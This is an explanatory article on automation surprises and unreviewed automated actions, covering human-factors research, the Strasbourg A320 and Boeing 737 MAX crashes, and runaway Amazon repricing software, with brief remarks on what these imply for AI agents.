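# Failures of automated systems that act without review, and what they suggest for AI agents

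## What automation surprises are and how they came to be studied

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that a person would otherwise do. Autopilots hold aircraft at their assigned height and trading programs buy and sell shares, mostly without incident. In many such systems, nobody checks an action before it takes effect, so a mistake can spread far before anyone sees it.

In a hypothetical online shop, software resets every price in the catalogue overnight. An employee enters a pricing rule with the decimal point in the wrong place. By morning the program has repriced forty thousand items, customers have ordered several thousand of them, and the warehouse has sent out the first parcels. A clerk with a label gun could make the same mistake, but only on one shelf, and would probably notice by the third item. The program can misprice the whole catalogue at once without any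 part of it breaking.

### Basic terms

Human review is a person's examination of a machine's output or planned action, with the power to stop it before it takes effect. A shop manager who reads a list of last night's automated price changes in the morning is monitoring the program rather than reviewing its changes, because customers have already ordered at the new prices. A latent fault is a defect that goes unnoticed until a later change or event triggers it, such as a bad pricing rule for a category that the shop does not yet stock. Wrong prices are a silent error if they set off no alarm and pass the shop's checks.

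An automation surprise occurs when a machine does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. Because the definition depends on the operator's expectations, a machine can surprise its operator while working exactly as its designers intended.

Two human habits make surprises worse. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants, usually after it has worked well for a while. Seldom checking a system that almost never fails is not complacency in this sense. Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than the other evidence available. It can lead to an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, such as a clerk overlooking a forged invoice because the fraud detector raised no alert. It can also lead to a commission error, in which a person acts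 on the machine's wrong advice, such as a clerk freezing a genuine payment because the detector flagged it, even with the signed contract on the desk. Psychologists have been measuring these habits in experiments since the early 1990s.

### The flight deck and the control room

Much of this vocabulary comes from aviation. By the late 1970s, cheap microprocessors had made it practical to automate much of what airline pilots did by hand. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, a paper for NASA, Wiener and Curry (1980) wrote that the question was no longer whether engineers could automate a task but whether they should, and suspected that cockpits might already have too much automation. They also saw reasons to automate further. Investigators blamed human error for over half of aircraft accidents, and one analysis of a large US airline found that saving 3% on fuel could raise profits by 23%. Crashes into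 terrain had also fallen sharply since Congress required ground-warning devices in 1974, though pilots complained about false alarms.

Wiener and Curry distinguished automation that controls the aircraft while the pilot monitors it from automation that monitors the pilot's actions and sounds an alarm. A cockpit can have a lot of either or both. They expected low levels of automation to cause high workload and fatigue, and high levels to cause boredom, complacency and loss of skill. They acknowledged that their evidence for loss of skill was thin, because no accident report had yet named it as a cause. They relied on people who trained pilots, including a manager who had doubled the en-route training of co-pilots returning from a highly automated airliner to an older one.

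They also guessed that operators of a machine that frequently fails expect trouble and get good at handling it, while a machine that rarely fails gives them little to catch. A machine of middling reliability may be the most insidious, because it works well enough to look dependable and its operators may be unable to cope when it fails.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) turned such worries into a connected argument. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, where operators in a control room keep temperatures, flows and pressures within bounds. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one might expect.

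Her argument starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to engineer the operator out. But the designer makes mistakes too, and these can be a major source of trouble in operation. The designer also can automate only the tasks that he or she knows how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of other tasks, often with little support for doing them. In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

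Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around its target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent a long time just watching may have become a novice again. Yet operators are usually asked to take over when something is already wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. The operator should then be more skilled and less busy than average, but is unlikely to be either.

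Operators' knowledge also decays without use. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they recall best what they use often. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would have no chance to acquire. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to step in at once lacks that preparation and must decide on minimal information.

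The operator must also monitor the system. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An automatic alarm can do this job, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not help, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. A more basic problem is that the plant's owners installed the computer because it could make decisions faster than a person and take more factors into account, so no person can check each decision as it is made. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable, using human judgement that the owners had already found inadequate for the task. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task."

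The most successful systems, those that rarely need help, may therefore require the largest spending on operator training. Bainbridge suggested that operators regularly take manual control, or practise on a simulator where that was impractical. She thought a process should shut itself down if stopping it is cheap and simple, which is not the case for an aircraft in flight. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can recover the process. Wiener and Curry had noticed the same problem in autopilots that disengaged so gently that the crew did not realise it.

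Bainbridge's paper bases its argument on other people's studies and reports no experiment of her own. Some parts of the argument apply to other kinds of work better than others. The half-hour limit on attention comes from studies of people watching a nearly static display, which is a different task from reading a stream of proposed payments. The loss of practice applies more widely, since it requires only that a machine do the work that used to teach people the job. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, extend her reasoning to training, written procedures and design. They argue that all three treat human variability as a defect, even though people improvise to fill the gaps that designers leave.

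### Surprise, misuse and disuse

During the 1990s, researchers studied pilots in a new generation of computerised cockpits. *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997), a chapter in a handbook of human factors, treated the confusion these cockpits caused as a subject in its own right. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) summarised the wider research, which drew on interviews, surveys, incident reports and flight simulators. Pilots describing incidents asked questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

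An automation surprise begins when the crew's idea of what the automation will do stops matching what it will actually do. The cause may be a mode error, in which the crew gives a command that would be right in one setting while the machine is in another, or the system may have changed its setting without a new instruction. Crews generally discover the mismatch later, from the aircraft's odd behaviour rather than from their displays. For instance, the aircraft may fly straight through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then, the crew may have little time to recover.

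Woods and Sarter found the danger greatest when three conditions meet:

- the machine acts without an immediately preceding instruction;
- its users have gaps in their understanding of how it behaves in different situations;
- it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

None of these conditions is unique to aircraft. The online shop's overnight program would meet all of them if its owner did not know how the pricing rules combined.

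Such breakdowns occurred occasionally in everyday flying and mostly did no harm, largely because skilled crews worked around them. A clean record can therefore owe as much to a system's users as to its design. When accidents did happen, developers tended to reply that the equipment had performed as designed and the crew had erred, while others blamed automation itself. Woods and Sarter rejected both explanations and attributed the failure to poor coordination between crew and machine, which calls for clearer feedback as well as better training. In *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, Dekker (2019) still found the literature split between accounts that focus on the individual's thinking and accounts that look at how people and equipment make sense of a situation together. He favoured the latter, drawing on an accident in which the people involved had been given no appropriate training,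 written guidance or documentation.

Operators can also trust automation too much or too little. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four ways people relate to automation. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch it on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions, and disuse is the neglect of automation that could have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, which makes the operator's role a by-product of the automation. That role is similar to Bainbridge's arbitrary collection of leftover tasks, and Parasuraman and Riley noted that abuse encourages misuse and disuse by operators. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of misuse, in which a cruise ship drifted off course for 24 hours because its crew failed to intervene when the navigation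 system malfunctioned, and one of disuse, in which some paper-mill operators refused to work with automatic controllers at all.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, partly because even an accurate detector can give mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose a dangerous condition is present in one of every 10,000 checks, and a detector catches 99% of real cases but also sounds on 1% of safe ones. Over 10,000 checks it will give about one true alarm and 100 false ones, so an operator who disbelieves each alarm will be right about 99 times in 100. Parasuraman and Riley observed that designers often overlook this base rate when they trade missed cases against false alarms. Soft warnings, which the user can dismiss, are especially exposed to this problem. A hard limit, which the software enforces and the user cannot click past, works whether or not the user believes it.

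### Levels of automation

How much a person can intervene depends on how the designers divided the work between person and machine. Wiener and Curry had already asked whether a system should make a change and then inform the operator, or wait for the operator to acknowledge it first. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave the standard answer, a ten-level scale adapted from earlier work by Sheridan and William Verplank.

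| Level | What the computer does | Review before the action? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The person chooses |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The person chooses |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The person chooses |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Yes, through an approval step |
| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | Only if someone looks in time |
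| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | No |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | No |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | No |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | No |

Acting without review begins at level 7. Level 6 also counts when the time for a veto runs out with nobody at the screen. Level 5 depends on an approval step, where the software waits for a person to say yes before it acts. This step protects against errors only as well as that person checks. If they approve every request by reflex, the system is in effect operating at level 7, even though its design documents still list it as level 5.

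Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A fraud detector may gather and analyse records with no human involvement but leave the accusation to an official. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a payment account. It may shift between levels within a single job, reading files freely but pausing before it spends money.

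### Tight coupling

The damage an unreviewed action does also depends on what the machine connects to. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), described two properties that make some systems prone to disaster. Interactive complexity means small failures can combine in ways that designers did not anticipate and operators cannot work out at the time. Tight coupling means the parts have no slack between them. Processes run fast and are hard to halt, and failed parts are hard to isolate, so one failure sets off the next before anyone understands the first. Loose coupling leaves spare time and other ways of getting the job done. In the online shop, a warehouse that ships every order at once is tightly coupled to the pricing program, and a few hours' delay before dispatch would loosen the link. Perrow held that systems with both properties will have serious accidents from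 time to time however well people run them, and that extra safety devices often increase the danger by adding complexity.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accepted Perrow's diagnosis but found his conclusion too pessimistic. They argued that he had considered only one engineering remedy, adding backups, when engineers can also remove hazards, simplify a design or loosen its coupling. Their example is air traffic control, which divides the sky into sectors with tightly controlled handovers and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers can correct a mistake before it endangers anyone. Software companies can create similar slack with a staged rollout, releasing a change to a few machines first and to the rest only if those keep working. Collins, in *Charles Perrow’s Normal Accidents*, notes that Perrow did mention looser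 coupling, though it looked difficult in most of the systems he examined. Slack also involves a trade-off, because designers often choose tight coupling for the functions and efficiency it makes possible.

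## Cockpit automation from the Strasbourg crash to the Boeing 737 MAX

Much of the early evidence on automation surprises concerns the flight management system, a computer that became common on airliners in the 1980s. Pilots type in a route, with the altitudes and speeds they want along it, and the system flies it. For quick changes, they use a separate panel below the windscreen to dial in a single target, such as a heading or an altitude, and choose a mode, which determines how the system reaches that target. The system also changes mode by itself, for instance when the aircraft gets to its target altitude. Small lettering on each pilot's main display shows which modes are active.

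### Testing pilots on the flight management system

In the late 1980s the psychologist Earl Wiener surveyed pilots of the Boeing 757. Of those with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55% agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20% said it had modes they did not understand. To learn what the surprises were, Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. Because so few replied, the survey is better evidence of the kinds of trouble pilots had than of how often they had it.

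Many of the problems involved the modes that manage climbs and descents. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000. They complied without correcting the cruising height in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190 while they worked out why. Once they got it to descend, it dropped at 6,000 feet per minute as the computer steered it back to the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control. Another 28 reports described mode changes that the pilots had not commanded.

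Wiener had reduced pilots' questions about the automation to three, and Sarter and Woods found that each matched a group of reports. Pilots lost track of what the system was doing when its current targets were spread over several screens. When it changed modes without their command, they asked why it had acted. They could not tell what it would do next if they misunderstood how the modes interacted. Woods and Sarter later added a more urgent question from their interviews: "How do I stop this machine from doing this?"

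Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. The crews picked up the routine procedures quickly, but in later sessions some could follow the steps for operating the system and could not explain why those steps worked.

For their main experiment, the researchers put 20 airline pilots, one at a time, through an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and six were finishing their training. An instructor played both the other pilot and the air traffic controller. The researchers built the flight around weak points found in earlier studies, and questioned the pilots during quiet periods. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route. The pilots did much worse in unusual situations and at predicting what the system would do.

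| Task | Pilots who got it right, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abort a take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on | 4 |
| Predict both messages that the display shows during the take-off run | 5 |
| Recall the height at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 |
| Name all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode | 3 |

The aborted take-off shows how a pilot can know a procedure and still get it wrong. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle is still driving the engines towards take-off power. If the pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting it, the levers move forward again. Sixteen pilots forgot to disconnect it, and three realised their mistake when the researchers asked directly. One of the four who got it right thought that disconnecting was standard procedure and did not know what it prevented. Experienced pilots did not do markedly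 better on this question than those in training.

The researchers also switched off the signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The only sign on the main display was that certain symbols disappeared, and some pilots took several minutes to notice even though they were looking straight at it. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

These failure counts do not measure how often pilots fail in service, because the sample was small, the pilots were volunteers, and they described the aborted take-off rather than performing it. But the same gaps appeared in the survey, the training sessions and the experiment, so a few weak pilots are unlikely to explain them.

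Sarter and Woods concluded that the usual idea of a mode error was too narrow because it came from simple devices such as word processors, where nothing goes wrong until the user presses a key. A flight management system can change mode while the pilot does nothing, so the pilot's mistake may be a failure to step in. It can also enter a mode as a side effect of another command. If an Airbus A320 was already levelling off at its target altitude when the pilot chose a lower one, it could enter a mode called open descent, with the engines idling. Sarter and Woods thought this had contributed to a crash at Bangalore in 1990, in which the crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact. They also warned that pilots entered rates and angles of descent in the same display window, where the two looked almost the same.

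### Air Inter 148

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg from Lyon in darkness and cloud, with 96 people on board. The captain had planned to follow a guidance beam towards one end of the runway and then circle round to land from the other. When the controller warned of a delay, the captain decided to approach from the landing end instead, where there was no guidance beam. Air Inter's crews seldom flew this type of approach. The controller guided the aircraft back by radar to shorten the procedure, but this left it to one side of the approach path. The crew had about a minute to correct their course, lower the flaps and wheels, and start descending.

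The captain had calculated a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. On the A320, a button switched the autopilot between two pairs of modes. One pair included flight-path angle, in degrees, and the other included vertical speed, in feet per minute. Pilots set both values with the same knob and read them in the same window. A descent of 3.3 degrees appeared as -3.3, and one of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as -33 because the window left off the last two zeros.

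An aircraft flying at 137 knots covers about 13,900 feet in a minute. At a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, whose tangent is about 0.058, it loses roughly 800 feet of height in that minute. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) gives the same figure as the correct rate. The Strasbourg aircraft instead settled into a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the intended rate.

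The aircraft hit a mountain about a minute after starting its descent, killing 87 people. For roughly the last 40 seconds, the vertical-speed reading should have been amber, the colour for an abnormal value. With 28 seconds left, the captain noticed that the aircraft was gaining speed and extended the airbrakes, apparently without asking why it was speeding up. Some 12 seconds later he remarked that they would have to watch the descent, but the co-pilot was calling out their position relative to the approach path, and both went back to steering. An automatic voice called out "two hundred" feet one second before impact.

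Little in the cockpit helped the crew catch the mistake. On the control panel, the digits were three times as large as the letters that named the mode. Air Inter's pilots had learned to check each setting on their main display, which showed the selected heading, speed and altitude but not the selected rate or angle of descent. The vertical-speed scale stopped at 2,000 feet per minute, and beyond that the pilot had to read a small number. The crew were also less likely to notice because they skipped the height checks the procedure required and hardly spoke to each other. The captain had flown the A320 for 162 hours and the co-pilot for 61.

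Later accounts often present the confusion of -3.3 with -33 as the established cause. The Commission of Investigation was more careful, and wrote that it could not determine the reason for the steep descent with certainty. It kept three explanations:

- The captain entered 3.3 after forgetting to change mode, or after pressing an identical button beside the knob.
- He meant to use vertical speed but absent-mindedly dialled in the digits from his briefing.
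- The control panel malfunctioned.

The commission called the first two explanations "quite probable" and the third "very improbable". Only the first is a mode error in the strict sense, because in the second the captain knew which mode he was in. All three assume that the crew did not notice the result.

The commission could not show that the layout of the controls had caused the accident, but it thought the layout made such mistakes more likely and could have played a part. In its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface*, it asked for unambiguous units in the window and for the selected rate or angle to appear on the main display. French prosecutors later charged Airbus's former chief engineer over the aircraft's design, and Flight International reported his acquittal.

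### The Boeing 737 MAX

At Strasbourg, the autopilot was probably following an instruction the crew had given by mistake, but in the two 737 MAX crashes, the software acted without any instruction from the crew. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, explains that Boeing had added this software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make the new model handle like the previous generation of 737s. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large, it tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

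A 737 has a sensor for this angle on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The Indonesian accident report of 2019 traced the fault to a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated.

MCAS repeated its command because its designers had not limited it to one correction. Each command could last nearly ten seconds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. A pilot could stop and reverse the movement with thumb switches on the control column. But five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS would activate again if the angle-of-attack reading was still too high, as it was when the sensor was faulty.

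Pulling back on the control column, the pilots' natural reaction, did not stop it either. On a 737, pulling the column against the stabiliser's movement normally cuts off the electric motor that drives it. Boeing disabled this cut-off while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back. Barshi and colleagues point out that the same pull would therefore stop a faulty autopilot but not a faulty MCAS, and that the crew had no cockpit indication of which one was moving the stabiliser. They class this as a mode error, even though nobody had chosen a mode.

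The Lion Air crew had other problems before MCAS acted. The captain's control column began to shake as the aircraft left the ground, which warns that the wing is about to stop producing enough lift, and it kept shaking throughout the flight. Other alerts showed that the left and right instruments disagreed about speed and altitude. When the crew raised the flaps, as pilots normally do after take-off, they unknowingly allowed MCAS to activate. Each time it did, the captain countered it with the thumb switches, but he never told the co-pilot he was doing this. After 21 activations he handed over control. The co-pilot corrected too little, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

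Neither pilot knew that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. After the crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded airlines of an existing procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself, in which the crew switch off its electric motor. The evening before the crash, another crew had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the motor and landed safely.

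The procedure did not save Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. The Ethiopian investigators found that the crew switched off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser's hand wheel against the force of the air. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing had judged the risk of an MCAS fault on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise it and respond correctly. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that Boeing's engineers had tested this assumption in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would, but without the shaking column and other alerts that a failed sensor would also set off. The test pilots therefore had one problem to diagnose, whereas the Lion Air crew had several. The NTSB recommended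 that manufacturers consider every alert a fault could produce when they estimate how pilots will respond.

The US House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would react to an unwanted MCAS activation in four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and had judged the outcome catastrophic. The committee blamed Boeing's assumptions and secrecy as well as weak oversight by the FAA. A panel appointed by the US Transportation Department had earlier judged the certification system effective overall, but wanted better protection from undue pressure for Boeing employees who approve designs on the FAA's behalf (Claims Journal, 2020).

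### The safety record of automated flight

Airline safety improved over the decades in which these accidents occurred. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968 to 1977, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018 to 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. The risk fell by a factor of almost 40. Automation helped reduce it, as did more reliable engines, better training and better air traffic control, but the totals do not show how much each contributed.

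The effect is easier to isolate for ground-warning devices, which sound an alarm when an aircraft is about to fly into terrain. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, a history of the Strasbourg accident, gives US figures for crashes in which crews flew a working aircraft into terrain. The FAA began to require the device in 1975. In the five years before that, there were on average 2.8 such crashes a year. From 1979 to 1989 there were three in total, while the earlier rate would have produced about 31. Other safety measures may account for part of the fall, but pilots' reports also suggest that the device helps. Of 64 crews who reported an alarm to a confidential US scheme between 1983 and 1991, at least 35 said it had prevented an accident.

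The Air Inter aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, so the crew got no automatic warning that the autopilot was flying them into a mountain. French testers and Air Inter's crews had encountered many false alarms in trials of the equipment in the 1970s, so France did not require it and the airline chose not to fit it. By the time of the crash, about 95% of the world's large airliners carried such a system. Air Inter had begun buying units for its A320s but had not yet installed them.

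Trippe and Mauro (2015) describe the effect of automation that controls an aircraft as "largely positive", because it reduces errors caused by fatigue and flies more precisely, although their paper, *Understanding Automation Surprise*, is about its failures.

### Pilot error and poor feedback

Investigators have explained accidents like these in two ways. One is that a trained crew mishandled a situation they should have been able to manage. The NTSB concluded this about Atlas Air flight 3591, a cargo flight that crashed in Texas in 2019 after somebody accidentally activated the mode for abandoning a landing. AVweb's *NTSB Cites Pilot Performance In Atlas Air Crash* reports that the board mainly blamed the first officer, who became disoriented and put the aircraft into a steep dive. He had concealed a history of training failures. The other explanation is that the machine gave its operators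 too little information, or the wrong kind, for ordinary people to understand it in the time available.

Investigators of the Ethiopian crash disagreed about the role of the crew's performance. Ethiopia's 2022 report attributed the accident to repeated MCAS commands based on a false sensor reading. The NTSB, which had taken part in the inquiry, agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the report neglected the crew's performance. It believed the crew could have recovered by following the procedures available at the time. The Lion Air crew who landed safely the evening before the first crash are evidence for this view.

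In the experiment by Sarter and Woods, 16 of 20 pilots forgot to disconnect the automatic throttle. An error that common is more likely to come from the training or the equipment than from a weak pilot, so replacing individual pilots is unlikely to help. The MAX crashes also show that feedback can be poor even when a crew receives many signals. The Lion Air crew had a shaking control column and a series of alerts, but none of them identified the software that was moving the stabiliser.

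Everyday incidents suggest that the two explanations often describe different parts of the same event. Trippe and Mauro reviewed US airline crews' 2012 reports to a confidential safety database and found 234 automation surprises. Of the 213 whose origin they could trace, 66% were set off by a pilot's inappropriate action. This suggests pilot error, but in 72% of those cases the pilots were reacting to something else, usually a new instruction from air traffic control. In 64% of all 234 cases, the aircraft's speed or position had already changed substantially before the crew noticed. Because pilots choose which incidents to report, these percentages may not hold for all surprises.

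The explanation for a crash determines what people fix. A finding of pilot error leads to more training or stricter procedures, while a finding of poor feedback leads to a new design. After Strasbourg, the industry changed both procedures and design. Air Inter stopped pairing two pilots who were new to the A320, and the control panel now shows a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as -3300. When the FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, it also required simulator training for pilots and new software that compares both sensors and gives only one command each time the angle becomes too high.

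## Pricing programs that set a $23.7 million book and one-penny goods

The pilots in these accidents were at the controls, but businesses that sell through Amazon often leave their prices to a program that runs day and night with nobody watching. Several sellers may offer the same product on one Amazon page. Many use repricing software, which checks competitors' prices and changes the seller's own by a fixed rule, such as staying slightly below the cheapest rival. A seller with thousands of products could hardly do this by hand, but when the software sets a bad price, it stays up until somebody notices.

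### The price of *The Making of a Fly*

In April 2011, *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's classic work of developmental biology, was out of print. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), the biologist Michael Eisen describes a laboratory colleague's attempt to buy a copy from Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, the cheaper for $1,730,045.91 plus $3.99 for shipping. The other cost $2,198,177.95, according to Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011). Eisen at first suspected a joke, but both sellers were established businesses with thousands of customer ratings.

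The next day both prices were close to $2.8 million. Eisen kept reloading the page until he had worked out the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Applied to the first day's prices, the two rules give this sequence:

| Step | profnath | bordeebook |
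|---|---|---|
| First day | $1,730,046 | $2,198,178 |
| profnath undercuts | $2,194,441 | $2,198,178 |
| bordeebook raises its price | $2,194,441 | $2,788,233 |
| profnath undercuts | $2,783,493 | $2,788,233 |
| bordeebook raises its price | $2,783,493 | $3,536,675 |

The last figure is within a dollar of the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen saw at the end of the second day.

Each full cycle multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684, so it rose 27% a day. Eight more cycles raised it about 6.7-fold, from $3,536,675.57 to the peak of $23,698,655.93 that Eisen recorded on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's price.

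Starting from about $135, the price would take about 51 cycles to return to its peak under the same rules, since 1.2684 raised to the 51st power is roughly 180,000. If the spiral began at a similar price and always ran at one cycle a day, it had been going for about seven weeks before anyone at either business intervened.

After the correction, the price rose again. It was back up to $237.19 on 23 April, according to Anderson (2011) in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*. Three days later bordeebook was asking $976.98 for the only new copy still listed, according to the newsletter AskWoody. Whoever reset the price had probably left at least one of the pricing rules in place.

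Eisen could only guess at the sellers' motives. He presumed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. Bordeebook's rule was harder to understand, because it guaranteed that a cheaper new copy was always on the same page. Perhaps bordeebook expected buyers to pay extra for a seller with so much good feedback. Eisen thought it more likely that bordeebook did not have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it had to charge well above profnath's price to make a profit. If he was right, each rule made sense for its seller, and the absurd price came from the combination.

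### When pricing rules feed back on each other

The same arithmetic applies to any two sellers who each set their price as a multiple of the other's. If one multiplies by *a* and the other by *b*, a starting price *P* becomes *P* × (*ab*)ⁿ after *n* cycles. The price grows without limit if *ab* is above 1, shrinks towards zero if it is below 1, and stays the same if it is exactly 1. A seller who knows only *a* cannot tell which will happen. Profnath's rule helped to push the price into the millions, but it would have driven the price down against a rival that was also undercutting.

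If two sellers each undercut the other by 1%, each cycle multiplies the price by 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, which halves it in about 35 cycles. At one cycle a day, somebody has about a month to notice before the price halves. Programs that respond every minute would halve it in just over half an hour. Any software that applies the rule could fall into this loop, including a language-model agent told to stay just below its rivals.

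Eisen observed that neither program had a built-in sanity check on its prices. A fixed cap in either program would have stopped the escalation, without any coordination between the sellers. If bordeebook had capped the book at $200, its price would have risen from $134.97 to about $171 and then stopped at $200, with profnath's copy at $199.66. A $200 cap in profnath's program would have held bordeebook's price at about $254. The book would still have been overpriced next to a used copy at $35.54, but the error would not have kept growing after the first week. A minimum price would likewise stop a loop that drives prices down.

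Competitors can also manipulate programs that follow predictable rules. Eisen and his friends started thinking about how to exploit two sellers whose prices they could forecast to five significant digits. A reader of the trade site ChannelX later described a man who had phoned a BBC radio programme to say he did this for a living. He sold about 1,000 products without repricing software. He would cut his prices so that competitors' programs cut theirs, wait for the competitors to sell out at thin margins, and then raise his own again. Those programs were working as intended, and a minimum price would only limit how much their owners lost.

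### One-penny goods on Amazon UK

An absurdly high price mostly just costs the seller a sale. An absurdly low one attracts buyers, and the loss grows with every order.

RepricerExpress, a small company in Derry, Northern Ireland, supplied repricing software to businesses that sold through Amazon's British site. At about seven in the evening on Friday 12 December 2014, the software began sending Amazon wrong prices, many as low as a penny. The company told EcommerceBytes (*Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*) that new prices were correct again within about an hour of the first reports. Correcting the wrong prices already on the site took a few more hours. *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (Channel 4 News, 2014) quotes an email sent to clients at 23:08, when the company was still restoring the original prices.

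Several sellers learned of the fault from other people or from a surge in orders. A competitor called Martin Le Corre, who sold toys and games, to ask whether he knew that all his listings were priced at a penny. He told The Guardian that he had 1,600 orders by the end of the hour (*Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas as glitch cuts prices*). He took his shop offline at once, but Amazon had already marked more than £30,000 worth of goods as dispatched. Judith Blackford, who sold fancy dress, rang Amazon that night and found the support line closed until morning.

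#### The cause and the minimum price

The cause remains uncertain. Fortune reported that the software kept repricing goods in a self-reinforcing loop until they reached a penny. That is consistent with programs undercutting each other, but the company's statements at the time gave no cause, and Channel 4 News still described the cause as unclear three days after the fault.

A loop cannot fully explain the one-penny prices. Sellers gave RepricerExpress a minimum price for their goods, and the software was never supposed to go below it. Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* says only that this safeguard "was ignored". If the minimum had worked, a loop would have made many goods cheap, but would not have cut their prices to a penny. The company had advertised its service as "risk free and safe in every way", so its customers had little reason to think they needed a second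 check.

As a second check, Amazon could flag suspicious prices, but sellers could switch the feature off. After the fault, RepricerExpress's chief executive, Brendan Doherty, urged them to leave it on. In an earlier failure, in 2012, another repricing service briefly listed goods at a penny, reportedly affecting about 100 sellers.

#### How much the sellers lost

Nobody published a reliable total. Business Insider's *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p* attributes the most quoted figure, up to 75 million items, to Feedvisor, which sold a competing repricing service. The article also reports that the fault hit around 2,000 sellers, which would mean an average of up to 37,500 items each. That seems too high for the small family businesses described in most of the coverage. Feedvisor's own blog post two days after the fault, *Nightmare Amazon-Repricing-Glitch Before Christmas* (Ben-David,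 2014), mentions only "hundreds" of sellers.

Individual sellers' figures are more useful, although most are their own early estimates:

| Business | What the owner reported |
|---|---|
| MB Housewares (toys and games) | 1,600 orders; over £30,000 of goods marked as dispatched |
| Baby Best Buy (baby clothes) | 30 to 40 orders a minute; £25,000 to £30,000 lost |
| Kiddymania (fancy dress) | 675 items sold; £15,000 to £20,000 lost |
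| Go2Games (video games) | £10,990.78 of goods shipped for £146.59 |

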